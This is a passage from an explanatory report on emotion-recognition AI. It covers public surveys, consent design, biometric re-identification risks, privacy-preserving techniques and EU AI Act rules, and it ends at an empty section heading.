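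The survey also asked people to describe benefits and risks in their own words. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that 51% raised privacy concerns about emotion recognition at work, 36% mentioned wrong inferences that employers would accept as accurate, and 33% mentioned unjust decisions about jobs. The same person could raise several of these concerns. Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues analysed 395 people's answers about mental healthcare. These respondents saw possible benefits, such as preventing harm, but feared inaccurate diagnoses and patients having less say in their own care.

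### Other surveys

The newest surveys are about being recorded by smart glasses, not about having one's emotions inferred. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's trade association, Bitkom, reports that 43% of respondents aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to, 76% did not want other people's glasses to record them, and 82% wanted a clearly visible sign during recording. If all respondents answered the first two questions, at least 19% had used or would like to use smart glasses but did not want other people's glasses to record them.

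In a January 2026 survey by the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, 67% of respondents saw smart glasses as a threat to privacy, according to *Smart Glasses*, a leaflet from UODO, the Polish regulator. The CNIL's *Smart glasses* announced an action plan in response to the results.

UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a US survey about emotion recognition itself. Nearly 600 people rated their comfort with it in 11 settings, including cars, consumer research and job interviews. They were most comfortable with it in healthcare, but comfort was low even there. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise. The announcement says that minorities were less comfortable, but its more specific results show that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, with exceptions including public spaces and job interviews. This broadly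 fits the earlier study, in which Black participants were more comfortable, and is a reason not to assume that "marginalised groups" share a single opinion.

*On manipulation by emotional AI* reports a nationally representative survey in Britain in which large majorities worried about manipulation through social media and "emotoys", toys that respond to a child's emotions. Participants in the study's earlier discussions feared that companies would secretly exploit users' weaknesses. A consent form that described only the data, and not how the company meant to influence people, would not address that fear.

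### Reading emotions without knowing whose they are

A shop that scores faces for emotion and discards the images at once may argue that it doesn't need consent because it never identifies anyone. In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) assumed such claims were true and asked whether the practice could still harm privacy. The evidence included 33 interviews, 21 with people from industry and the rest with campaigners, lawyers and regulators.

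Advertisers and retailers were the least concerned. Realeyes, the company behind the Mars sales study, had no objection to working with the retailer Mothercare to track customers' emotional states. Several advertising agencies argued that emotionally relevant advertisements benefit the public as well as businesses. An interviewee from the agency Havas doubted that people mind much, since they keep using social media that critics call invasive.

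EU data protection law gives some support to the industry's view that emotion readings from people who cannot be identified "belong to no one". *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) explains that the GDPR does not apply if the person is neither identified nor identifiable. Its example is a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by people's age, gender and mood.

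Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International told McStay that a system of this kind "is still taking something from me". McStay develops this into an argument based on dignity, that people should have control over their own bodies and experiences whether or not anyone knows their names. McStay borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Orla Lynskey, who observes that data protection law barely applies to an intrusive strip-search. The human right to a private life covers it.

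McStay also argues that groups can have a right to privacy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi compares most people to sardines. The net is meant to catch the whole shoal, so protecting a single sardine requires protecting the shoal. If screens at one station detected unusual anxiety among its commuters, an advertiser could treat them all differently without identifying any of them.

The strip-search comparison is overstated, because a strip-search is humiliating and the person knows it is happening. Still, it shows that someone's privacy can be violated without identifying them. Someone who reads a stranger's diary over their shoulder on a train has intruded, even if neither learns who the other is. The industry could argue more convincingly that shop assistants read customers' faces all day and few people object. But customers can see the assistant looking and can look back, and the assistant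 doesn't record scores for head office.

Anonymity removes some serious risks, because insurers and employers cannot act on a reading that nobody can trace to a person. But a screen can still be used to exploit someone's mood while they stand in front of it.

In 2015, McStay surveyed 2,068 people in Britain about five uses of emotion detection, including advertising screens and voice search. On average, 50.6% were "not OK" with emotion detection in any form, while 39% accepted it if it was anonymous, including 8.3% who accepted it even if it was linked to them. The rest did not know. Among those aged 18 to 24, 31% were "not OK" with it, compared with 66% of those aged 65 and over.

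At a 2016 workshop, 21 participants from industry, regulators, campaign groups and universities agreed that emotion detection should not be covert, even if it identifies nobody. McStay doubted that this agreement would last, because companies were partly motivated by fear of bad publicity.

### Proposed remedies

Asking for consent to each type of inference would tell people what they are agreeing to. Someone could accept a stress score but refuse a depression score from the same wristband. Nierula and colleagues mention a recommendation for tools that ask for consent in advance and signal when they are recording sensitive data. The request has to cover a type of inference rather than each reading, because a watch that asked before every two-minute reading would interrupt its wearer 480 times in a 16-hour day. No request helps someone who is afraid to refuse, and even a few well-written ones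 can wear people down until they press "yes" without reading.

Notices at the point of sensing are meant to prevent secret recording. Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* reports that the European Data Protection Board wants smart glasses to signal recording with bright lights, sounds or voice cues. The board's statement is not legally binding, according to B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026). UC Today's *Do Smart Glasses Need Tougher Privacy Safeguards?* describes another idea, a button that the wearer must hold down while filming. Such signals help only if wearers can't disable them, and Kimery (2026) reports new measures against tampering in *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*.

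A notice lets people object or walk away, but doesn't give them a full choice. It may also make them more guarded. The European Data Protection Board warns that people may suppress spontaneous behaviour when they think somebody's glasses could be recording them.

Inoshita favours a right to see and correct inferences. This would help people whom the system has misread, but correcting a label can require them to reveal more about themselves. An employee whom the software has marked as angry might have to explain that they were grieving. People should therefore be able to reject a label without supplying the correct one. The right would do little for anonymous shoppers, because the shop would have to identify them to show them its inferences.

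Data protection law already requires organisations to limit the data they collect, and Roemmich and Andalibi want to extend this principle to the inferences they draw. A drowsiness camera would then measure eyelids and never estimate mood, and a market research firm would calculate only the curve for the whole audience if its software allowed that. Limiting inferences protects people even if they never read a notice, because a company cannot leak or misuse a label it never produced.

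Researchers have paid little attention to whether people consent to having their emotions inferred. In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) reviewed 62 papers that tried to protect privacy in emotion recognition by technical means. Of these, 39 described the input data, such as faces or brain recordings, as sensitive, but very few described the inferred emotions that way. A system that treats only the input as sensitive could protect a recording carefully and still give the resulting score to a manager. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that researchers could also refuse to design such systems.

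Minimising inferences requires someone to decide which ones are necessary, and a company that profits from mood data will probably decide that many are. It also does not remove the recording, and later software could infer more from it.

Bans make the most sense where people can't realistically refuse, as when an employee needs the job. The EU has taken this approach for work and education. In the United States, Andalibi's *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025) calls for regulation, arguing that the technology often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve. The Knowing Machines Project asked the FTC to consider rules banning or limiting commercial tools that lack scientific support and harm consumers.

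A ban on emotion recognition protects people who would be afraid to refuse it, but it also overrides those who sincerely want to consent. It works best when the people whose emotions are inferred gain little from the technology, which is easier to argue for employees than for patients.

### When consent rules get in the way

Strict consent rules could block uses that help people. Someone with advanced dementia cannot give informed consent to an app that detects pain, so a rule that accepted only the person's own consent would exclude the patients the app is for. Requiring consent can also skew screening. If people who hide their depression are the most likely to refuse a voice test, the test will miss many of the people it is meant to find.

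Smart glasses raise a similar difficulty. The European Data Protection Board recognises that they can help disabled people, for example by describing hazards aloud. But a blind wearer could not collect consent from everyone on a busy pavement. Bitkom favours public education and better product design over bans and wants accessibility to be a mandatory consideration. Soares reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen acknowledges the possible benefits for medicine and disabled people but says they do not exempt the devices from EU law.

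The objection is strongest where the person who benefits cannot consent. A relative or legal representative can then decide, as long as staff check the result and use it only for care. The objection is weaker for the glasses, because a blind person needs to know about a kerb or an approaching bicycle, and software can detect both without inferring any pedestrian's mood. A wearer who does want help with expressions, such as an autistic person, has a better claim to an exception, but could start with friends and relatives who have agreed. Some people who hide their depression have chosen to do so.

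### Two consent texts for a stress-tracking wristband

Imagine a company, Example Ltd, that sells a wristband with a pulse sensor and a skin conductance sensor. It could show new users this text:

> By activating your band, you agree that we and our partners may process sensor data, including heart rate, to support your wellbeing and to provide, personalise and improve our services. See our privacy policy for details.

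The text never mentions stress, so a user could reasonably think the band only measures their pulse. "Improve our services" could cover training new software on the readings, and "partners" could be almost anyone. The user also can't refuse without giving up the product they paid for.

A better version might read as follows, with an invented accuracy figure:

> Do you want a stress score? You can say no and still use your band to count steps and measure your pulse.
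>
> If you say yes, Example Ltd will use your pulse and skin conductance to estimate how stressed you are. Exercise, heat, coffee and illness can also raise the score. In our tests with new users, only 4 in 10 high scores came at times when people said they felt stressed.
>
> Only you can see your scores in the app. We store them for 30 days so that you can view them on all your devices, and then we delete them. We do not give them to employers, insurers or advertisers, or use them to train software.
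>
> We will not estimate anything else about your feelings or health, such as depression, unless you agree to that separately.
>
> You can reject a score without telling us how you felt. You can turn scoring off and delete your scores at any time under "Stress" in the settings.
>
> [Turn on stress scores] [No, thanks]

The longer text includes the conclusion and how often it is wrong, which gives users a reason to doubt a high score. It separates the stress score from the rest of the product, and the two buttons make the user's answer clear. Most people could read it in about a minute.

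Users still have to trust the company to keep its promises, and someone whose insurer offered a discount for wearing the band would still not be consenting freely. Example Ltd could test whether people understand the text by asking new users, a week later, what the band infers about them and who can see the result. If many answer that the band only measures their pulse, the text needs rewriting.

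## Misuse of stored emotion data and technical protection

Even if a company keeps every promise in its consent text, others may obtain its stored emotion data through a bankruptcy, a data breach or a court order. The recorded signals can identify the wearer and reveal facts about their body, and an employer, an insurer or the police may want the stress scores derived from them. Engineers have several ways to limit the damage, but most of them protect the recorded signals better than they protect information about the wearer's emotions.

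### Recognising someone by their heartbeat

Researchers usually remove names before they share biosignals, but this offers limited protection because the signals themselves can help identify people. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, varies between people because their hearts differ in size, position and electrical pathways.

In a linkage attack, someone who has recordings labelled with people's names, perhaps from a leaked fitness app, trains a model on them and then searches an anonymous archive for the same people. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, using data from just over 100 people in five public datasets. Their model either matched each eight-second ECG sample to a named person or, if its confidence was too low, labelled the sample "unknown". Its accuracy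 was about 85% in the main comparison, 74% when the attacker did not know who was in the archive, and 72% when the recordings contained artificial noise.

At the best confidence threshold, the model missed 12.8% of the people it had trained on and mistook 15.6% of strangers for one of them. The second figure matters more in a large archive. If an archive held recordings of 10,000 people and the attacker had named recordings for 100 of them, the model would recognise about 87 of the 100 but also match about 1,544 strangers, so only about 5% of its matches would be correct. Identifying everybody in a large archive therefore looks hard. An attacker who already knows that a colleague took part in a particular study of 50 people has a much easier task.

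The test was probably also easier than a real attack. The named and anonymous samples came from the same datasets, apparently often from the same recording, so the electrodes were in the same place. The datasets also differed in equipment and in patients' heart conditions, which would help a model narrow down the candidates.

Brain recordings can also identify people long after they are made. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025) cites a model that recognised people from their EEG with over 95% accuracy in a group of 109. In another experiment, with 12 people, ten seconds of EEG were enough even when the recordings were almost a year apart. For ECG, *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports identification accuracy of 75 to 100%, depending on the device, the length of the recording and the time between recordings. It adds that several ECG datasets are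 freely available online because their publishers thought the data were unlikely to be linked to names. People whose ECG data leaks can't easily change their heartbeat pattern the way they could change a password.

### What else the signal reveals

Many wearable devices keep the raw signal and send a server only a short list of features, which seems safer. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) tested how much such a list reveals. They used EEG from 36 people who first rested and then did mental arithmetic, and reduced each stretch of EEG to 17 numbers, such as the power in each frequency band and the differences between the left and right sides of the head. They then used standard classifiers to predict from these numbers whether the person was resting or doing arithmetic, as well as the person's gender, age group and identity among the 36.

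The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that a classifier can't score well by always choosing the most common one. The best classifier scored 0.788 at distinguishing arithmetic from rest, which the system was designed to do. It was more accurate at identifying gender from the same numbers, scoring 0.858, against 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.789 for age group, against 0.333 for guessing, and 0.692 for identity, against 0.028.

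Some of this accuracy may come from the same shortcut that inflates emotion scores, since a model that recognises a person also gets their gender and age right. When Gomasta and colleagues divided the data differently for another part of the study, the same 17 numbers gave only 0.691 for gender and 0.322 for age, which is no better than guessing. Identity stayed at 0.718. The experiment is good evidence that features identify people, but weaker evidence that they reveal a stranger's age.

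Pulse readings give only a rough indication of a person's age. In *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026), a model that used only the pulse waveforms of surgical patients estimated their age with an average error of 9.3 years. The average error was 11.9 years for a baseline without useful information and 10.0 years for a model that had the patients' sex, height, weight and blood pressure.

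The more serious risk is that stored data could reveal a person's health. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023) found that pulse recordings from wearables carry information about people's medical conditions beyond what their demographics and heart rate would predict. Someone who turns on a stress score may therefore give the company data it could later use to estimate their risk of heart disease, even if the stress score itself is worthless.

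### Employers, insurers and the police

An employer that buys a mood-monitoring system receives the readings directly and does not need to break into a system to get them. In Universiteit Leiden's *AI and emotion recognition* (2025), the philosopher Alexandra Prégent says such readings interest personnel departments, which would like to know how trustworthy people are, and security companies, which would like to spot people before they become aggressive.

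The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a column from the *Financial Times*, lists some attempts to monitor mood at work. An executive at the office-rental company WeWork once proposed using cameras and microphones to track the mood in its buildings, and the company had a prototype that gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile. Microsoft has filed a patent on recording body language and expressions in meetings. Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. The column also cites the consulting firm Gartner's estimate that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor their employees in some way.

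That estimate covers keystrokes, screenshots and location, so it doesn't show how many employers track emotions, and companies never use most of their patents. Still, the estimate suggests that many employers already have systems that could store a mood score. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor at Syracuse University, told the columnist that remote work during the pandemic got people used to monitoring. Stanton thinks cameras that track expressions could be useful as long as nobody uses them for negative feedback. But stored scores can outlast the manager who agreed to that condition, and a later manager could use them to decide whom to lay off.

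The United States has no equivalent of the EU's ban on emotion inference at work.

There appears to be no documented case of an insurer charging someone more because of an emotion reading, but General Motors' driving data reached insurers, and emotion readings could reach them the same way. US health insurers generally may not charge people more for existing illness, but life and disability insurers often can, which gives them an incentive to seek records showing months of low mood.

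Police have already used heart data in a criminal case. In 2016, a man in Ohio told investigators that he had packed some belongings and carried them out of his burning house. Police got a warrant for his pacemaker data, and a cardiologist who reviewed the data thought his account highly improbable. Prosecutors charged the man with arson, and a judge admitted the data as evidence, but the man died before the trial. The data did not include inferred emotions. If his watch had also logged "anger" an hour before the fire, prosecutors would have had an apparent motive, and a jury might not have heard how often such labels are wrong.

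Chowdhary and colleagues note that emotion inference has reached policing and border control. Between 2016 and 2019, the EU-funded research project iBorderCtrl developed software that questioned travellers through an on-screen border guard and checked their faces for signs of lying.

### The surgeon and the correct reading

So far, the danger has mostly been that somebody acts on an inaccurate reading. In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, Prégent (2026) asks what would happen if the technology worked. Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes one of the thesis's scenarios. A surgeon arrives at the hospital to operate, and an emotion recognition system flags her as unstable. Her employer takes her aside and stops her from operating. Her distress comes from a painful divorce and from worry about a child, but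 she had deliberately kept these problems out of her work and insists that she can do the operation. To get back to work, she would have to explain her private life to her employer and contest a decision the hospital has already made.

The system correctly detects that the surgeon is distressed, but nothing in its reading supports the hospital's conclusion that she is unfit to operate. People often do skilled work while going through a divorce. To justify its decision, the hospital would need evidence that this much distress makes surgeons more likely to harm patients, and ideally that it has this effect on this surgeon.

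On the other hand, the patient is unconscious and can't judge the surgeon's state, and some surgeons who are unfit to operate will hide it. The hospital therefore has a good reason to check surgeons' fitness. It could do this more directly than by reading emotions, for example by testing for alcohol. It could also limit hours or make it easy for colleagues to speak up. If it did use an emotion reading, it could show it only to the surgeon, who could then ask a colleague to take over without giving a reason.

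Storing the flag would make her position worse. It could come up again when she applied for promotion, or if a patient she saw the following week sued the hospital, since the patient's lawyer would certainly ask for it.

Prégent argues that people have several roles, such as surgeon, parent, friend and neighbour, and normally decide for themselves how much of one role to bring into another. Accurate emotion recognition would take that decision away. In another scenario, an official apologises in public after a fatal incident, while a system reports that the official feels no real regret. Prégent points out that a public apology is partly a ritual that acknowledges what happened and accepts responsibility, and that people who deal with tragedies every week can't relive each one. This seems right, although the public already speculates about whether politicians mean their apologies, and a device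 would mainly make that speculation look like fact.

Prégent mentions early detection of neurological disorders as a possible benefit of the technology and does not reject it altogether. The surgeon's case is a useful test for technical protections because her employer is the system's intended user and no data leaks.

### Keeping the data on the device

The simplest protection is to do the whole calculation on the watch, phone or laptop and send no data. Ademtew and Goytom built their smartwatch stress detector this way. The model takes up about 4 megabytes and classifies a reading in 0.05 milliseconds.

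Its F1 score was 0.623, compared with 0.826 for the best model that could also use a chest sensor. The gap therefore comes from relying on a wrist sensor, not from keeping the data on the wrist. Sending the readings to a larger model elsewhere might not have helped, because the larger neural networks in the study did worse than the small model. Both scores are probably higher than they would be for a new user, because the researchers randomly split overlapping stretches of data from the same 12 people between the training and test sets.

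Local processing is harder for voice, but possible. The interview tool by Mak and colleagues took 157 seconds to process a two-minute interview on a desktop computer without a graphics card or calls to outside services.

When a device processes recordings locally, an attacker who breaks into the company's servers won't find them, and the police can't get them from the company. But the police can still seize the device, and a partner who knows the phone's passcode can open the app. If the app uploads its results, the emotion score still leaves the phone, though the pulse data stays there. Local processing also protects whoever controls the device, who may not be the person whose emotions it infers. Mak and colleagues' tool keeps an interview away from cloud companies, but the interviewer still gets a chart of how agitated the other person sounded.

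### Federated learning

Developers can train a model on many people's data without collecting it in one place. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to, say, a thousand watches. Each watch adjusts the model to fit its own readings and sends back the adjustments but not the readings. The server averages the adjustments, updates the model and repeats the process.

The adjustments depend on the readings, so they can reveal the readings. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images almost perfectly from the adjustments they had produced, although the method worked only for very small batches. Secure aggregation reduces this risk. Each pair of watches shares a random number, which one watch adds to its adjustment and the other subtracts. If Anna's true adjustment is 0.2, Ben's is 0.4 and the random number is 7, their watches send 7.2 and −6.6. The server can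 calculate the sum of the true adjustments, 0.6, but not either adjustment on its own.

The more people differ, the more accuracy this approach loses. That could be a problem for emotion recognition, since the smartwatch models of Kunc and colleagues beat guessing only when each was trained on one person's data, and adding other people's data removed the gain. An average over a thousand wearers might therefore work poorly for all of them.

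Gomasta and colleagues point out that federated learning protects recordings only during training. If the finished product sends features to a server every two minutes, anyone with access to the server can try to infer identity or gender from them.

### Differential privacy

A trained model can reveal whose data it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tests whether a model behaves as though it had trained on a particular person's recording. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a company that trains a model on anonymous records of epilepsy patients together with data from its own headband users. Anyone who could show that a person's recording came from the epilepsy archive would learn that the person had been diagnosed with epilepsy. Researchers have carried out such attacks on some EEG classifiers, but not yet on the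 large general-purpose brain models the paper discusses.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, for example because Anna's readings are in D but not in D′. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and let S be any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

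P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference Anna's data can make. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. If a result has a 10% chance without her data, it has at most a 27.2% chance with it. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the chance with her data is at least 10% / 2.72, or 3.7%.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna took part. With ε = 1, examining the model can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the maximum is 99.97%, so the guarantee alone ensures almost no protection, although real attacks usually fall well short of that maximum.

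To train a model this way, software calculates how each training example would change the model, caps the size of each change, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. In practice, the guarantee usually also includes a small extra allowance, called δ. Buyers should ask whether ε covers a single reading or all of a person's readings. If it covers a single reading and Anna contributed ten, the ε for Anna can be ten times as large.

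The guarantee covers only the people in the training data. The finished model can still infer stress from the pulse of anyone who later wears the wristband, and if the training went well, it does so nearly as accurately as if it had been trained without the noise.

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, shows that privacy protection can easily be applied to the wrong part of a system. Tai studied three large EEG models that turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can use. From the embeddings, Tai could partly recover the original signal's strength at different frequencies, even for people whose data had not been used to train the attack. Adding differential privacy with ε = 4 or 8 left this leak essentially unchanged. This result was almost inevitable, because Tai added the noise to a classifier that used the embeddings and left the model that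 produced them unchanged. A company could do the same and truthfully advertise "differentially private training". Tai did not reconstruct raw recordings or identify new people, and the strength of a frequency band reveals far less than a diagnosis would.

Differential privacy suits averages much better. Suppose 500 people watch an advertisement and each gets a smile score between 0 and 1. One viewer can shift the average by about 1/500, or 0.002. With ε = 1, the standard method adds random noise of about that size, which no advertiser would notice. A curve with one point for each of 30 seconds needs 30 times as much noise, about 0.06 per point, because one viewer can shift all 30 points. That could hide much of the curve, since most viewers show no expression most of the time. With 5,000 viewers, the noise would shrink to 0.006 per point. The research firm still has every face on file unless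 it deletes them, so the noise protects viewers only from the people who receive the curve.

### Training a model to forget who someone is

Gomasta and colleagues tried to remove the private information from the features before they left the device. In their system, NeuroPriv, a neural network called an encoder turns the 17 features into a new set of numbers. One network uses these numbers to detect mental arithmetic, while three others are trained to infer gender, age group and identity. Training adjusts the encoder to make the arithmetic detector more accurate and the other three networks less accurate. After training, the device needs only the encoder and sends out only the new numbers.

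The researchers then trained new attackers on those numbers and compared the method with two simpler defences, one that adds random noise to the features and one that blanks the eight most revealing features. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after each defence.

| Defence | Arithmetic or rest | Gender | Age group | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.608 → 0.602 | 0.691 → 0.633 | 0.322 → 0.415 | 0.718 → 0.594 |
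| Blanking eight features | 0.608 → 0.608 | 0.691 → 0.664 | 0.322 → 0.363 | 0.718 → 0.518 |
| NeuroPriv | 0.788 → 0.781 | 0.858 → 0.563 | 0.789 → 0.467 | 0.692 → 0.206 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.028 |

NeuroPriv's starting values differ from those of the simpler methods because the researchers divided the data differently, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Noise and blanking made individuals somewhat harder to recognize but hardly affected gender recognition. NeuroPriv reduced gender recognition to close to chance and lowered performance on the intended task by less than one percentage point.

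The method still allowed people to be identified with a balanced accuracy of 0.206, about seven times the rate for guessing. The test also involved only 36 people in a laboratory, and it used mental arithmetic rather than emotion. Most importantly, the encoder learns to hide only what its designers list. Nobody trained it to hide epilepsy, so an attacker who looked for signs of epilepsy might find them. If the intended task were detecting sadness, the method would be meant to preserve signs of sadness.

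### Altering the signal

Some researchers change the recording itself so that people can share it without revealing whose it is. Adding random noise works poorly, since it barely hindered the attacker in Wang and colleagues' ECG test. More targeted methods alter the patterns that identify a person.

*Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) suppresses identifying information in the covariance of an EEG, the pattern of how strongly the signals at different electrodes rise and fall together. According to its ethics statement, an attacker who uses other aspects of the signal instead can still identify people quite well, and the paper claims no protection against that. The statement adds that a defence whose strength people overestimate would be worse than none. This seems a little too strong, but an organisation that trusts such a defence may well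 publish data it would otherwise have kept private. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* criticises earlier work for not examining how much identifying information remains in EEG after anonymisation.

Altering the data can also hide the emotion. Chowdhary and colleagues describe one method that adds noise to speech so that emotion recognition fails, and another that changes face images so that software can't detect micro-expressions, the brief involuntary movements people make when trying to hide a feeling. Mingliang Chen and colleagues edited face videos so that remote PPG software finds no pulse, or a false one, while the video looks the same to a viewer.

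Most of the techniques above rely on the company to apply them, but a caller could use a filter of this kind without asking anyone, at least on their own phone or laptop. The protection may not last, because a company can train its next model on altered recordings. A filter on her laptop also wouldn't help the surgeon in a hospital corridor, where the camera belongs to her employer.

### Privacy as data security

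Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed papers to examine what technical researchers think they are protecting. They searched the two main computing databases, ACM and IEEE, and the proceedings of a computational linguistics association for papers from 2019 to 2024 on ethical problems of emotion recognition. Papers added from reference lists brought the total to 3,815. They kept the 62 that used a technical method to address privacy.

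Thirty-nine papers treated the input data as sensitive, but only six discussed what might be sensitive about the inferred emotions. A third of the papers (21) treated privacy as data security, meaning that people's privacy was safe as long as nobody stole the recordings. Thirteen papers presented privacy as an obstacle to collecting enough training data. Almost all the papers mentioned the people whose data they used, but only four described those people's worries in any detail, and only one included a study with prospective users. Only two methods in the collection, both filters, were designed to prevent emotion inference.

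Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that the field has reduced privacy to security. They draw on contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. Under this principle, a stress score that a patient shares with a therapist should not reach a manager. They argue that technical methods alone can't solve this problem, and that researchers should talk to the people affected and ask whether the inference does any good at all.

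The counts support the complaint about neglect, with some reservations. A paper on federated learning may not mention the sensitivity of emotions because it is about a technical method, and such a paper needn't discuss who should have access to the data. The review also classified what researchers wrote and didn't measure how well their methods worked.

These techniques also do more than secure data. Contextual integrity is about where information goes, and a watch that never sends its readings anywhere prevents every inappropriate flow from the company's server, including sales to insurers, disclosures to the police and employees' sharing of recordings, more reliably than any privacy policy. Adding noise to an audience curve can likewise keep an advertiser from learning how any one viewer reacted.

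These measures protect people from outsiders and from the company that runs the service, but not from the organisation that uses the system. If that organisation is the one a person has reason to fear, encryption and federated learning can work perfectly and it will still receive the reading. The hospital could process the surgeon's face on a device at the theatre door, delete the image within a second, train its model with ε = 1 and remove every trace of her age and gender, and she would still have to explain her divorce in the corridor.

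## European Union law on emotion recognition

Even with technical protections in place, the hospital could use emotion recognition on the surgeon in the European Union only if it complied with two laws. The AI Act bans some emotion recognition and treats most of the rest as high-risk, while the GDPR governs any processing of personal data, including video of the surgeon's face.

### Four questions under the AI Act

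The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition come down to four questions:

1. Does the system identify or infer a person's emotions or intentions?
2. Does it do so from biometric data?
3. Does someone use it on people at work or in education?
4. If so, is the reason medical or to do with safety?

The European Union's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Using such a system at work or in education is illegal except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is legal under these rules, but the system normally counts as high-risk, and the organisation using it must inform the people exposed to it.

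Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) contains the ban, Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use at point 1(c), and Article 50(3) contains the duty to inform.

### What counts as an emotion, an intention and biometric data

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "emotion" broadly. The term includes an "angry attitude", so a vendor can't avoid the rules by calling the output an attitude instead of an emotion. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, and merely detecting a smile does not count as emotion recognition.

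It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, because the definition mentions them and the ban does not. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, considers it unclear whether the ban covers software that predicts from employees' faces in video calls who is about to resign. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission has confirmed that it does, and the Dutch data protection authority takes the same view. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a court might hesitate to extend a ban with such large fines beyond its wording. The question may matter less in practice, since such software probably works by detecting an emotion such as frustration.

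Biometric data include most of the signals covered so far, but not written text. The European Commission specifically lists eye movements, heartbeats and brain recordings.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, so a general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because it can answer a question about a face. But the ban also covers how a system is used. A manager who uploads a recorded meeting to a chatbot and asks who seemed annoyed would probably break it, whatever the chatbot's provider intended. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it less clear whether the ban applies when a transcription tool offers mood readings as a secondary feature. An employer would be wise to switch that feature off, because the ban's wording doesn't require emotion inference to be the tool's main function.

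### Work, education and the two exceptions

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans define the workplace as any physical or virtual space where people work, and they count recruitment as part of it. Their definition of education covers every level, as well as admissions. The Dutch authority also includes home working and distance learning.

The ban is meant to protect people who depend on an employer or a school. It has no exception for consent, so an employee's signature on a form does not make the system legal. The ban does not cover customers, even when they are in a workplace.

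The medical exception covers only therapeutic uses of medical devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. It does not cover general monitoring of wellbeing, such as detecting stress or burnout. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent theft or fraud. The employer must also show an explicit need, limit how long it uses the system and on how many people, and not reuse the data for anything else.

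The surgeon's hospital could argue that it reads her face to protect patients' lives, but it would have to show that this is strictly necessary, which looks difficult when more direct checks are available. Even if it succeeded, it could not later use the stored flag to decide on her promotion, and the system would still be classed as high-risk.

### Dates and fines

The high-risk rules for emotion recognition were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. These are the dates as they now stand:

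| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

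Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared, on how providers should manage quality.

The delay leaves a 16-month gap in which a shop must tell customers that a screen reads their moods, but the AI Act does not require anyone to check whether the readings are accurate. Systems sold before 2 December 2027 are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor with a weak product therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027. The exemption may not last long for software that changes with every update.

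The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum for breaking the duty to inform or the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for scoring its employees' moods, but at most €60 million for secretly scoring its customers' moods. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

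### The duty to inform

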